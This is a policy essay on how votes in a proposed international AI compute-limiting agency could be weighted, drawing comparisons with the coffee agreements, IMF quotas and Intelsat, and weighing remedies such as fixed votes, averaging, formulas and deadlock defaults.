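If votes followed compute today, the United States could pass any two-thirds decision alone. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), it controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, which would give it about 750 of 1,000 votes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

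China would have about 55 votes if the agency counted chips and about 110 if it counted electrical power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that give China 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 5.5 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which also draws on Epoch AI, puts China's share at around 11 per cent when measured by electrical power.

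Less efficient chips probably explain much of this difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, whose chips together match the speed of 81,000 H100s. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, roughly twice what Koopmanschap and Barten allow for an H100. China would therefore have reason to ask the agency to count power, while the United States would have reason to ask it to count operations per second.

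Even the H100-equivalent has competing definitions. Scher and colleagues compare chips by their speed in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI in using 8-bit. Members would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in Malaysia counted towards Malaysia's share or the United States'. In 1987, Brazil's negotiator raised much the same problem about measuring coffee.

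A single site could bring a country several votes. Horinger would bring China about four, measured against the 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but that would bring China more votes only if computing capacity elsewhere grew more slowly.

With shares this unequal, small changes in compute limits would not alter who could pass or block a decision. The United States would need an ally to pass proposals only if its share fell below two-thirds, and China could block alone only if its share rose above a third. The harder fight would be over whether to adopt such a voting rule at all, because China would be unlikely to join an agency in which one rival could outvote everyone else. A commenter on the critique of Plan A doubts that other democracies could even have much say, because China would object that it could be outvoted.

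### Building before the count

If governments knew that their compute on a future date would determine both their limits and their votes, they would have a strong reason to build as much as they could before then. Suppose A, B and C in the three-country example hold 40, 35 and 25 units of compute, and C doubles its holdings to 50 before the date. C's share rises from 25 to 40 per cent. A's falls from 40 to 32 per cent, so A loses its blocking minority even though it has as many chips as before.

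A country can buy chips much faster than coffee growers could expand production, because a new coffee tree takes three to five years to bear. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exports of three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Adding three million to China's 1.12 million chips, and to the world total, would raise its share from 5.5 to about 18 per cent and bring it more than 120 extra votes. By comparison, all the changes in coffee quota shares in 1987 came to 1.5 per cent of the total.

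China probably could not do this with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, a key component, its output in 2028 would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. American export policy would therefore largely determine how many votes China could gain before the date. Congress might see each licence to sell chips to China as giving it votes as well as hardware.

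If every country rushed to build, the shares might end up much the same, but the world would have more compute when the limits began. Overplanting had a similar effect on coffee, and it lowered the prices growers received. Extra compute would add to the danger the agency was meant to reduce.

Members could avoid a rush by choosing a date that had already passed, which would favour whoever was ahead then. That choice would also become outdated quickly, because AI chips typically last only a few years, according to the notes to the Institute's *Article VI*, on chip production. A coffee tree can bear for decades. Five years after the date, a country's votes could depend largely on chips it had already scrapped.

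Votes based on declared use would create the opposite problem, because a country would have to keep using compute to keep its votes. Suppose A decides that its models are becoming dangerous and leaves half of its 33 units unused for four years, while B and C use all of theirs. A's share of declared use would fall to just under 20 per cent and its votes to about 198, so A would lose power to the others by being more cautious. A could protect its votes by running its idle chips on pointless work, which would require only electricity. Some coffee exporters had a similar reason to fill their quotas in a bad year, but they needed coffee to do so.

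### Keeping compute out of the count

Governments might hide compute to escape the limits, or keep it where the agency did not count it, much as exporters sold surplus coffee outside the quota market. The effect on votes would depend on the version.

Before a reference date, a country would want the agency to count as much of its compute as possible, because a higher count would raise both its limit and its votes. It might claim broken or obsolete chips. Scher and colleagues' draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. That is a sensible safety rule, but under the past-date version it would let a country gain votes from broken chips.

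Once the limits applied, the same country would have reason to hide new capacity. Votes based on declared use would discourage this slightly, because undeclared chips would earn none. A country that hid a site the size of Horinger would give up about four votes and gain 81,000 H100-equivalents that nobody was monitoring. Few governments that wanted a secret AI project would change their minds over four votes. A country already at its limit would lose no votes, since it could not declare the site anyway.

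Small sites would be very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues would require governments to declare clusters more than 600 times smaller than that. Epoch AI had located the data centres housing about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that finding hidden capacity would be the first part of enforcement to become impossible.

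Some compute would legally fall outside the count, because Plan A would at first leave consumer hardware uncapped. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that members might have to cap it or redesign the chips if production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Until then, ordinary graphics chips would give a country more reserve capacity but no more votes. Coffee sold to non-members also earned no votes, but a country could use those sales to argue for a larger quota. It could not use secret compute to argue for a higher limit, because revealing the compute would expose a violation.

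### What a vote could be worth

Coffee exporters had little use for votes beyond protecting their quotas and influencing prices. An AI agency could let its members decide much more. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical staff propose changes to the training thresholds, approve training methods and grant exemptions, all subject to a veto by any Council member. Forethought would have members vote on when to release a model and what values to build into it. A government might accept less compute in exchange for more influence over such decisions, or refuse a cut that reduced its influence. No coffee exporter is on record as accepting a smaller quota in exchange for more votes, or as refusing a quota cut because it would lose votes.

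The power to block would be especially valuable, because a fixed compute limit weakens as training becomes more efficient. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* estimates that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, developers could do with 10^24 operations what had taken about nine times as many two years earlier. A country that blocked the agency from lowering the threshold to compensate would in effect loosen the limit. Scher and colleagues would let the agency's director lower thresholds in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless the Council agreed.

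*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past improvements in AI methods, measured how much compute each had needed, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. If so, members would have to keep lowering the limits, because the same amount of compute would produce more capable AI as methods improved. The coffee Council also revised its total quota often, but an old quota still allowed the same number of bags.

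### How far the coffee findings carry over

Countries would very likely fight over compute shares even if votes didn't depend on them. In a 2025 letter to the US Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP called for an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" in compute between the United States and China, although neither country's compute gives it any votes. The stakes are also far larger than in coffee. One per cent of the world's frontier chips is 202,000 chips, which would cost more than 6 billion dollars at the mid-2025 H100 price that Scher and colleagues give. A percentage point of the coffee quota was worth 20 to 30 million dollars a year.

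Compute limits would serve a different purpose from coffee quotas, which changes who would want them. Coffee quotas raised the price, and exporters with larger quotas generally gained more. A compute limit that prevented a catastrophe would protect a country with 1 per cent of the compute as much as one with 75 per cent. Countries with little compute would therefore have good reason to support a low total, as long as they could still use AI made elsewhere. The United States would give up the most. Halving every limit would leave the ratio between American and Chinese compute unchanged but halve the absolute gap that the committee wants to widen. Members could therefore disagree as sharply over the total as over the shares, even though changing the total would not redistribute votes.

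Plan A's permits would give countries some of the same financial motive to seek a larger share that they had under the coffee agreement. A binding cap would make permits scarce and therefore expensive, and a country with a larger share could sell more of them. Larsen and colleagues would pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend, so voters as well as companies would have a stake in their country's share. The revenue would be much like the quota rent that coffee exporters earned in the members' market.

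A coffee bag was also a better unit for its purpose, because the quantity of coffee on the market directly affected the price, whereas the quantity of compute is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the tonnage of warships, as a precedent. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* replies that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because no measure of a model's size reliably indicates its capability. An agency could still count chips well enough to calculate votes, but a country could become more dangerous with the same number of chips by using better methods.

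In coffee, importers could use their separate votes to stop exporters from setting quotas to suit themselves. The three versions above have no such group, so only the countries bound by the limits would set them. Forethought's plan has a partial substitute, since major decisions would need support from two-thirds of the nine founding members as well as two-thirds of the votes. The founders would include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply chips or the machines that make them.

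The slow, indirect link between quotas and votes in the 1980s would offer less protection in AI. A coffee exporter's votes took four years to reflect a new quota share fully, and an AI agreement might not last that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement to pause frontier AI while compute continues to grow. A country that cheats then needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the others have less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months with cheaper monitoring. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but even the longer period is well short of the four years that coffee votes took to adjust fully.

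What happens when members cannot agree would matter even more than it did in coffee. Under the 1983 coffee treaty, a deadlock over shares ended the limits. A similar rule for AI would favour whoever could build fastest once the limits lapsed, probably the United States at present. When coffee quotas ended, the Organization survived and members could try again. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built too early could cause human extinction. If they are right, members might have no second chance to agree. Their draft keeps existing limits in force when the Council cannot agree, as the 1962 coffee treaty did with basic quotas. That is safer in a deadlock, but it also lets a country that likes the current limits keep them by refusing to compromise.

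## Which voting rules would loosen the link, and what would each cost?

An agency could break the loop between limits and votes by stopping a country's compute limit from affecting its votes, or by stopping votes from affecting limits. The table applies five remedies to the earlier example of countries A, B and C, in the version where votes follow permitted compute. In that version, A gives up seven percentage points of compute in return for inspections. This leaves it with 330 of the 1,000 votes, too few to stop B and C from taking six more points two years later.

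| Remedy | Effect on the loop | A's votes two years later | Can A stop the second cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed votes | Limits no longer affect votes | 400 | Yes |
| Votes based on another measure | Limits no longer affect votes, if the measure is unrelated to compute | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure |
| Votes averaged over four years | Limits affect votes more slowly | 365 | Yes, for about two more years |
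| Limits set by a formula | Votes no longer affect limits | Depends on the formula | Members do not vote on shares |
| Second majority by country | Votes are no longer enough to change limits | 330 | No, because B and C are two of the three countries |

### Fixed votes

Negotiators could set each country's votes permanently in the treaty. Country A would keep its 400 votes after giving up compute, so it could accept the deal over inspections without weakening its position in later talks.

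Countries that expect to grow would object, because fixed votes become more outdated every year. Even votes that members can revise may lag badly. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), most votes depend on members' quotas. China has 6.40 per cent of the quotas and Japan 6.47 per cent, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), although China's economy is several times larger than Japan's. Shares of compute can change much faster than shares of the world economy. The first allocation of votes would also be harder to negotiate if every government expected it to last indefinitely.

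An expiry date would help with both problems. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, which built and ran a global satellite communications system, under interim agreements they promised to renegotiate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes this promise as a concession the United States made in return for favourable terms at the start. All sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink. In an AI agency, though, countries would probably build as much compute as they could before the renegotiation.

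A milder version would fix only part of the votes by giving every country more basic votes. The IMF already uses basic votes. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) gives Ethiopia's quota as 300.7 million special drawing rights (SDRs, the Fund's unit of account) and its votes as 4,459. At one vote per 100,000 SDRs, about 3,007 of these come from its quota, so the other 1,452 are basic votes. They make up a third of Ethiopia's votes but less than 0.2 per cent of the United States'. A fixed number of basic votes also loses weight as quotas grow. Zamora notes that the Asian Development Bank avoided this by setting basic votes at 20 per cent of the total.

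If half of the votes in the three-country example were basic votes, A would lose 35 votes by making its concession instead of 70. But A would also start with only 367 votes and end with 332, still too few to block the second cut.

### Votes based on another measure

Votes could depend on population, economic size or payments to the agency. A country could then accept a lower compute limit without directly losing votes. The limit could still affect its votes indirectly if the chosen measure depended on compute, as economic output may increasingly do.

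The choice of measure would greatly affect how many votes the two leading countries get. The table converts their approximate shares into votes out of 1,000, leaving out basic votes. It uses the quota of 82,994 million SDRs that the IMF lists for the United States.

| Basis for votes | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute, counting chips for China | 750 | 55 |
| IMF quotas | 174 | 64 |
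| Population | 40 | 170 |
| One equal share for each of the IMF's 191 members | 5 | 5 |

The United States would object to every row except the first. China would prefer population to IMF quotas, and Japan would prefer the reverse. Members would therefore argue over which measure to use, and then over how to define it, instead of over compute.

Intelsat had this kind of problem with its definition of use. Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres. Forethought points out that this raised the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

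Under the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, the more a member had been charged for using the satellites over the previous six months, the larger the investment share it had to take. In the treaty text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, a governor's vote on the board equals the part of the investment share that comes from listed uses, including international and domestic public telecommunications. The members could therefore count some kinds of use towards votes and exclude others.

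Intelsat based votes on recent use, as the declared-use version of an AI agency would. It did not have the same loop, because it existed to supply satellite capacity and members gained votes by buying more of it. In an AI agency, a majority could vote to reduce another country's use, which would also reduce that country's later votes.

Payments would be easier to measure than compute use, but basing votes on them would let rich countries buy influence. An agency could avoid this by accepting money that brings no votes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests something similar for a company that would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work as well as people can. Investors around the world could buy its shares, and different classes could carry different voting rights.

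The IMF already takes such money through the New Arrangements to Borrow, standing credit lines that some members provide in addition to their quotas. Japan provides 18.39 per cent of these credit lines, nearly three times its share of the quotas, and gains no votes from them. Governments evidently do not always demand votes in proportion to what they contribute. But Japan can expect the IMF to repay what it borrows, whereas a country that accepts a compute limit cannot get back the lost years of development.

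### Votes averaged over several years

Averaging delays the effect that a lower compute limit has on a country's votes, but does not prevent it. To keep the full delay when the world total is growing fast, the agency should average each country's yearly share of compute rather than the yearly amount. Country A would then have 365 votes at the time of the second cut, instead of 344, even if the total doubled every year.

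Members could also limit how many votes a country can lose at once. The IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas* (2018) discusses "dilution limits" to reassure members that stood to lose quota share. If an AI agency let a country lose at most 20 votes at each review, A would drop from 400 votes to 380, 360 and 340 over the first three reviews, and fall below 334 only at the fourth.

Countries catching up would object, because they would have to wait for votes that matched their compute. Governments would also argue about which years to count. China could ask the agency to exclude years when American export controls limited its chip purchases, much as Brazil argued that droughts and frosts should not permanently reduce its coffee quota.

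### Limits set by a formula

Members could write a formula for compute limits into the treaty and leave the calculation to the agency's staff. Votes could still depend on compute, but they would no longer help a country win a higher limit. The formula would also prevent A from trading compute for inspections, because members could not change individual limits.

The IMF has used quota formulas since its creation, but its members have not treated any of them as binding. The current formula, agreed in 2008, combines a country's economic size, its openness to trade, its reserves, and the variability of its foreign receipts and capital flows. The Diriyah Guiding Principles (IMF, 2026) describe the formula as a guide to be used alongside "other considerations deemed relevant by the membership". Members have agreed to develop a new formula because they disagree over whether the current one still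 meets their own criteria.

IMF members have reason to care about their quotas, which affect their payments, loans and share of any new SDRs as well as their votes. Recent reviews have mostly changed the total of all quotas.

| Review | Total quotas | Quota shares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14th, agreed in 2010 | Doubled | Some shifted towards emerging economies | The US Congress took more than five years to approve it |
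| 15th, ended in 2020 | No increase | No change | Old quotas continued |
| 16th, agreed in December 2023 | Up 50 per cent, from about 476 to 715 billion SDRs | No change | Still waiting for consents in October 2026 |

Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* reports that Congress delayed the changes from the 14th review, which gave emerging economies more influence. *Reimagining the IMF* argues that neither that review nor the 16th corrected a formula that favours high-income countries. The Saudi central bank governor, Al-Sayari, in a *Statement* to the IMF's ministerial committee, welcomed the Diriyah principles as a milestone after "nearly two decades of impasse". The principles call for quotas that better reflect countries' economic positions, without "excessive change" in any member's share in one review.

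In the IMF's 16th review, members avoided the argument over shares by raising every quota by the same percentage. Even this increase has not taken effect, because members with 85 per cent of the quotas must consent. According to the IMF's *Status of Consents*, members with 72.78 per cent had done so by 29 October 2025, up from 36.65 per cent a year earlier. The United States had not consented. It has 17.4 per cent of the quotas, so the other members together could reach only 82.6 per cent.

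The increase would leave every member's voting share the same, so the delay cannot be a fight over votes. But the increase would raise the American quota by about 41 billion SDRs, which Congress must approve. A cut in the American credit line would offset part of the cost.

The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) moved the deadline for consenting to quota increases to 15 November 2026. In April, the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that the US Congress would approve the increase that year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that the US Treasury was still working to secure approval in mid-October. The Treasury said any later change in shares should follow a new formula and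 members' relative positions in the world economy.

Countries that would lose under a compute formula would probably show the same reluctance, refusing to be bound by it or demanding exceptions. Members would also need a way to amend the formula as chips and methods changed. If votes on amendments were based on compute, countries with more compute would again have more influence over the limits.

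### A second majority counted by country

An agency could require a proposal to win both a weighted vote and a majority of countries. A country with more compute would still have more votes, but it could not use them to change the limits without support from many other countries.

Requiring a second majority would mainly protect small countries from large ones. If votes followed compute today, the United States could pass a two-thirds decision alone, and a second majority would force it to find allies. The rule would do little for a large country that the others had united against, as in the three-country example, where B and C win both majorities.

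Intelsat's founders made the United States seek allied support by requiring extra votes, rather than a minimum number of countries, for important decisions. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the votes and could not fall below 50.5 per cent. (Forethought gives the starting figure as 60.1 per cent. New members could take up to 17 per cent of all votes, reducing the founders' shares in proportion, so a start nearer 61 per cent fits the minimum better.) Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some European members had to agree. For decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so if they backed the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision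 but not block it for good. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Under the same rule in an AI agency, the United States would need 125 of the other 250 votes. Its allies could probably supply them, so China would still have little influence. A majority of countries would be harder to win. In an agency with the IMF's 191 members, a majority would be 96 countries, most of which have almost no advanced compute.

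The United States would probably object to giving those countries a veto. In 1962 it kept the Intelsat negotiations away from the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. But it later accepted permanent agreements that gave members equal votes in an Assembly and weighted votes in other bodies. An AI agency's members would also argue over whom to admit and whether a bloc such as the European Union should count as one country or many, since each new member could change the majority.

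Counting votes by group, as the coffee agreement did with exporters and importers, would reduce the number of countries needed. Zamora writes that in the African Development Fund, African members and donor countries each held 1,000 votes as a group, even though the African members made no separate payments. He attributes the donors' acceptance partly to their small stake in the fund. Countries with large amounts of compute would have far more to lose, so they would be less likely to accept an equal split.

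### What should happen in a deadlock?

Under the coffee treaties, a deadlock over basic quotas kept the old ones in force in the 1960s but ended quotas in the 1980s. An AI agency could also use a formula to set compute limits when its members deadlock.

| If members cannot agree | Who can afford to wait | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Old limits continue | Countries satisfied with their present limits | The limits restrain less as methods improve |
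| Limits lapse | Countries that can build fastest | A race to build dangerous systems |
| A formula applies | Countries that the formula favours | An error in the formula takes effect without a vote |

The IMF keeps its old quotas while it waits for members to consent to new ones. The delay has done little harm so far, because the IMF can borrow to maintain its lending. By October 2025, creditors accounting for 86 per cent of its bilateral loans had extended them, and the missing extensions had temporarily reduced its lending capacity by about 2 per cent. Because borrowing is an easy substitute, the United States is also under less pressure to decide.

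An AI agency would have no comparable substitute, and an unchanged compute limit would weaken as training became more efficient. Members could agree that the limit falls by two-thirds every year unless they vote to change it. This would cancel out the threefold yearly gain in efficiency estimated in the previous section. If efficiency only doubled each year, the effective limit would shrink by a third annually and reach about 30 per cent of its original level after three years. Under this rule, countries that wanted to develop more capable AI would have to persuade the others to relax the limit. They would probably challenge the agency's estimates of efficiency and try to influence who made them.

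The total and the shares could have different defaults for when members cannot agree. A formula could reduce the total while the old shares continued, and votes based on compute would stay the same. Countries that wanted larger shares would object, because a deadlock would keep theirs small, but the safety of the limit would not depend on settling that dispute.

### Would countries with the most compute join?

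The most serious objection to loosening the link is that a country with a large share of the world's compute may refuse to join an agency in which its votes do not reflect that share. A fairer voting rule would do little good if the United States stayed out, because the agency would then limit only about a quarter of the world's AI compute and the United States could keep building.

Zamora quotes Newcombe and colleagues, who concluded in an earlier study that the main test of a weighted voting formula is "acceptability", not abstract justice. He also reports that the African Development Bank had trouble raising private capital after it excluded rich countries to avoid their influence. In 1973 it set up the African Development Fund to bring in more money from those countries.

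Forethought argues that weighted votes and supermajorities like Intelsat's could give the United States primary control of a joint AGI project and its allies real influence, and it models its own proposal on Intelsat. But *Open global investment comparisons and critique* rates incumbents' openness to an "Intelsat for AGI" as low, and their openness to Bostrom's plan for a single American company with investors worldwide as medium. These ratings are Bostrom's and the article's own opinions, so they are weak evidence of what governments would accept.

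The United States has accepted less than proportional votes before. At Intelsat it agreed to cap its vote at 40 per cent from 1973, however much it used the system. It had the money and technology to build satellites alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed other countries' cooperation for ground stations. The benefit of joining a compute agency would be less obvious, because the United States would have to give up capacity it already had. Forethought also warns that the United States may be unwilling to trade later influence for early control if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

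Judging by the IMF, a large country may care more about being able to block decisions than about having votes in proportion to its size. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes there, although its economy is roughly a quarter of the world's. Major decisions need 85 per cent, so the United States can veto them, and the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* presents keeping this veto as a feature of the 16th review.

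An AI agency could offer the same protection. If votes were based on IMF quotas and decisions needed 85 per cent of them, the United States could block a decision with its 174 votes, but China could not with its 64. China would need a threshold above 93.6 per cent, which would also let many groups of smaller countries block decisions. It would be simpler for the treaty to give both governments a veto by name. Each could then accept a lower compute limit without fearing that the others would outvote it later. Other members would resent the privilege, and either government could stop the agency from tightening the limits unless a formula did so automatically.
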